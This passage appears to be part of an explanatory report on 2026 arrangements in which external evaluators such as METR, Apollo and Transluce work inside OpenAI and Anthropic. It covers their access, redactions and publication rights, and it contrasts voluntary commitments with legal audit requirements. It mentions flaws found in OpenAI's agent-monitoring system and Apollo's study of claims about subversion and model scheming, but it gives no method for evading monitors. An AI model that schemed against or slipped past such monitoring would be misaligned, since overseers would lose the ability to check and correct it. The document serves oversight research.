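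METR had weaker rights at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, it and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one researcher to study the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Somebody accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building.

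With their access, the evaluators found several vulnerabilities in the monitoring that OpenAI had not known about. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not reveal whether it had. A reader can rely on the evaluators' finding that the vulnerabilities existed, but they had not verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed them in its working safeguards.

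METR's longest exercise was its 11-week study of the speed-up at Anthropic, from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, reports that the study took about two and a half full-time staff and 15 interviews. If that is right, the work took roughly 28 person-weeks, compared with about six for the OpenAI pilot.

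This time METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence. METR could also publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

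One of METR's findings embarrassed Anthropic, its host. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR published this in the month when Anthropic was planning to go public. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have published it, so the finding is good evidence that METR was independent, but much weaker evidence that METR interpreted the hidden data correctly.

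Some of METR's evidence was also testimony. The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The figure came from interviews and informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system. Working inside the company let METR collect these answers but didn't make them accurate, and METR had found in its own experiment with programmers that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

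In October Anthropic announced more permanent terms, which one of its co-founders described as separate from that study. CNA reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact their reports, but they may publicly challenge the redactions. METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and much wider access.

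OpenAI followed on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine the four claims about subversion, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is about 100 person-weeks if they all work full time. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of a particular kind. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, which makes it more like a contractor than an auditor.

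The table compares four of the arrangements, as CNA, Apollo and Mowshowitz describe them.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Lowest tier | Anthropic must approve |
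| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Agreed models and periods; employees OpenAI has approved | Redactions that Apollo can discuss; special rule for what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Selected models and results | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish this unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers of Apollo's reports should look for such refusals, because several on the same subject would be a warning even if Apollo could not reveal what the employees had said.

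Critics say OpenAI has delivered less than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no evaluator can read the company's Slack and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may deter people from reporting problems in confidence.

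OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable, though it may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Those reasons are so broad that an outsider could rarely tell whether a refusal was legitimate.

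According to Mowshowitz, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A favourable report from Apollo could justify more confidence that OpenAI's models aren't scheming, but it wouldn't prove that OpenAI keeps those commitments.

### What is voluntary and what the law requires

Nearly all of this is voluntary. At the end of September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other large AI companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to independent external auditors. Tom's Guide says the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its November programme supports its commitments under the accord. But the accord doesn't require OpenAI to give any particular evaluator any particular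 access.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company can sign it to help show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act. An Illinois law will require audits from 2028.

Requiring an audit by law doesn't make the auditor independent. Under Gujarat's old system, plants had to have audits, but they hired and paid the auditors themselves, and many of the reports were false.
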